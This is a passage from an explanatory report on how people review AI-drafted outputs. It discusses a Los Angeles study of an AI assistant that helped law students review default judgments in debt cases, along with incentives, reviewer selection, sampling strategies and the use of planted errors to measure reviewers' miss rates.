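If most misses happen because the reviewer never sees the evidence, a tool that finds it should help. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool on debt cases in Los Angeles. When a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default after checking that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each case, which averages about 55 pages.

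The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant. Each student judged 12 cases on seven requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. For each part of a requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and showed the passages it was based on, and students could click through to the page. The assistant first searched the file for relevant quotations, discarded any it couldn't find in the original, and then wrote its explanation.

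The assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%. The table combines the seven requirements, using approximate counts calculated from the published rates.

| | Students alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught | 67 of 89 (75%) | 75 of 89 (84%) |
| Sound items wrongly rejected | 144 of 1,339 (11%) | 76 of 1,339 (6%) |
| Accuracy | 88.4% | 93.7% |
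| d′ | 1.9 | 2.6 |

Unlike most remedies, the assistant improved both the catch rate and the wrongful rejection rate. But about 68 of the 76 mistakes it prevented were wrongful rejections. Reviewers caught only about eight more errors with it, six of them on one requirement, so the gain in the catch rate could be due to chance.

The differences between requirements support the idea that the assistant helped with search. Reviewers had to comb through many pages to check the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, and the assistant cut errors on that requirement by 62%. To check that the creditor wasn't asking for more than the original complaint did, reviewers had to compare documents in known places, and accuracy rose only from 90% to 91%.

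The students may have gained mostly by following good advice. The assistant's recommendations were right about 92.7% of the time, only one percentage point below the students who used it. Those students caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students avoided. Shi and colleagues' raters also had a model's help, and did much worse on questions the model got wrong. Citations might explain the difference, since Worledge and colleagues cite research in which free-form explanations increased reliance on wrong advice and verifiable explanations reduced it. But no group in their study had the assistant without citations, so we can't tell how much the citations contributed.

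The study also contains some indirect evidence for checklists. In a sample of 92 cases, the court had granted every request, even though six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The unaided students, who answered an explicit list of requirements, rejected 73% of the cases with such defects. They also had more time than court staff, had recently been trained and knew that researchers were watching, so the difference can't be attributed to the list alone.

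The defects here were in papers filed by creditors, not in the AI's writing. For a drafted reply to a patient, the equivalent would be a link from each medical claim to the entry in the record that supports it, so the sentence about ibuprofen would appear beside the blood thinner. A missing sentence has no claim to link, so reviewers would still need something like closed questions about each required fact to catch omissions.

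Links also have to work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which discusses AI in regulated firms, recommends that buyers check that cited passages exist and run the same input three times to see if the output changes. It argues that a tool pays for itself under full review only if checking an output costs much less than producing it. This is an argument about costs, not a measurement of missed errors, but it fits the Los Angeles results, where the assistant helped most when an answer was slow to find and quick to confirm.

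For code, a test can provide the evidence if it checks for a risk specific to the task, as the Python users' successful tests did.

### Rewards, pledges and choosing reviewers

Rewarding people more for finding rare errors can help somewhat. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had online volunteers look for several targets, some rarer than others. When the rarer ones earned more points towards a lottery, people found them faster and missed fewer than when all targets earned the same. Rarity still had a larger effect than reward. One earlier study found that rewards restored the detection of rare targets, but two others contradicted it.

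Appeals to effort have a mixed record. Kunar and colleagues found that having volunteers sign a pledge to do their best reduced misses in a dull letter search but not in a search for cancers in mammograms, perhaps because the cancer search already felt important. Earlier, falsely telling people that they were missing a lot of cancers had reduced misses but raised false alarms. When Kunar and colleagues gave false reports about both kinds of error, hoping to reduce both, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. Reviewers misled in this way would also stop trusting their employer once they found out.

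It may be easier to find good reviewers than to improve weak ones. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a search task with rare targets and a set of short tests. Five measures explained more than half of the variation in how well the students found rare targets. Most of that came from one measure, performance on the same search with targets in half of the displays, which alone explained about 45% of the variation. An organisation could therefore learn a good deal about its reviewers from a short test with many planted errors, without waiting months for rare ones.

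The students who did best also took the longest to decide that nothing was there. An employer who selected people this way and then held them to a fast quota might lose much of the benefit. The test would also need to resemble the job, since the aircraft inspectors' results on one kind of part poorly predicted their results on another.

### Checking fewer outputs more thoroughly

Reviewers who are short of time could check a sample of outputs properly instead of skimming them all. The search model from *Counting the Bandages*, in which finding an error takes five minutes on average, shows when this works. Suppose a reviewer has eight hours to check 160 drafts, 16 of which contain an error.

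| How the reviewer spends the day | Errors caught, of 16 |
|---|---|
| All 160 drafts, 3 minutes each | 7.2 |
| 48 drafts chosen at random, 10 minutes each | 4.2 |
| 48 drafts that contain three quarters of the errors, 10 minutes each | 10.4 |

Reviewing a random sample catches fewer errors than skimming every draft, because reviewers find errors fastest in the first few minutes on each draft, and 112 drafts get no time at all. A reviewer who checks only a sample can do better only by choosing drafts that are more likely to contain errors. In this example, the 48 chosen drafts would have to contain at least 52% of the errors to match skimming everything. Replies to patients who take blood thinners might be a good place to start.

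The answer changes if each check has a fixed setup time. If the reviewer needs two minutes to open the patient's record before useful checking can begin, skimming all 160 drafts would catch 2.9 errors, while properly checking a random 48 would catch 3.8.

An AI system can choose which cases people check, but reviewers then depend on what it flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this approach for the main American food-aid programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by combining this with ordinary review. With perfect flagging, the figures were 21 and 27. Some ordinary review of unflagged cases therefore helps when the AI misses errors, though the simulation assumed how well people would correct errors rather than testing it.

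### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | Mainly acts on | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of planted errors with feedback | Expectation and decision threshold | More items to read, more false alarms | Volunteers, cytologists, airport screeners |
| Scattered planted errors | Expectation, which then guides search | 20% to 33% more items | Students searching for letters |
| Second reviewer | Search | About twice the time, more false alarms | Students, radiologists |
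| Evidence beside each claim | Search | Building the tool, reliance on wrong advice | Law students using AI recommendations |
| Warnings about misses | Decision threshold | More false alarms | Volunteers searching mammograms |
| Extra reward for rare errors | What people look for first | Money, neglect of other errors | Online volunteers |
| Deeper checks of risky outputs | Search | Errors in the outputs left out | Calculation and simulation |

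The law students were the most like reviewers of AI output, because they had to accept or overrule an AI system's recommendations. The students who came after the robot also checked a machine's work. In studies with reviewers of AI output, programmers improved after receiving feedback on finished tasks, but forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help people assess heart sounds. The evidence for the other remedies in the table comes from work with pictures, and their effects on text could be larger or smaller.

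### Measuring a reviewer's miss rate

An organisation can measure its own miss rate by planting errors in ordinary work. Evans and colleagues did this in a working breast-screening practice, and no radiologist noticed an inserted case. With AI-drafted replies, staff could take drafts that two people have carefully verified, add one error to each, and attach them to invented patient records. Clinicians should receive these drafts in their normal queue, and the software must block them after review so that none reaches a patient. Sending verified drafts without an added error through the same queue gives the false alarm rate.

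The number of planted errors determines how precise the answer is. If reviewers miss 40% of them, the true miss rate could plausibly lie in these ranges:

| Planted errors | Missed | Plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 22% to 61% |
| 50 | 20 | 28% to 54% |
| 100 | 40 | 31% to 50% |
| 400 | 160 | 35% to 45% |

About 100 planted errors are enough to tell a miss rate of 40% from one of 20%, but not from one of 35%. A clinic that handles 1,000 drafts a week could reach that number in ten weeks by planting ten a week. If 2% of its drafts already contain an error, the planted ones would raise that to about 3%, probably too small a change to make clinicians noticeably more alert. That would give an estimate for the whole clinic, but measuring each of ten clinicians as precisely would take 1,000 planted errors.

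A second reading of passed work checks the result, because the second reader looks for natural errors. *Ensuring radiology reporting quality across a national lung cancer screening program* describes a provider that has another radiologist reread a random 5% of the scans reported as clear. Suppose the clinic's reviewers catch 120 natural errors in 10,000 drafts and pass about 9,600. A second reader checks 480 of the passed drafts and finds four errors, which suggests about 80 in all the passed drafts and a miss rate of 80 in 200, or 40%. Because this estimate rests on only four errors, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 63%. It would be higher if the second reader also missed errors.

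Planted errors can give a misleading catch rate because the result depends largely on which errors are chosen. Large errors are easier to catch than small ones, as they were in *EduPanel*, so a clinic that planted only glaring mistakes could report a much higher catch rate than one that planted subtle ones, even if their reviewers were equally good. Staff can reduce this problem by copying errors, including omissions, from complaints and audits in roughly the proportions in which they occur, although these sources contain only errors that somebody eventually noticed.

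Reviewers may also learn what the planted errors look like. The students who kept seeing planted Ts got better at finding Ts but not Os, so a clinic that reuses the same few planted errors could see its measured catch rate rise without catching more natural errors. The clinic would need to keep some kinds of error out of training and use them only for measurement.

Planted errors need to be frequent to make reviewers more alert, but rare to measure how reviewers perform on an ordinary day, so using one set for both purposes creates a conflict. A clinic that plants many errors every Monday and measures its miss rate that day will learn little about how many errors its reviewers miss on other days.
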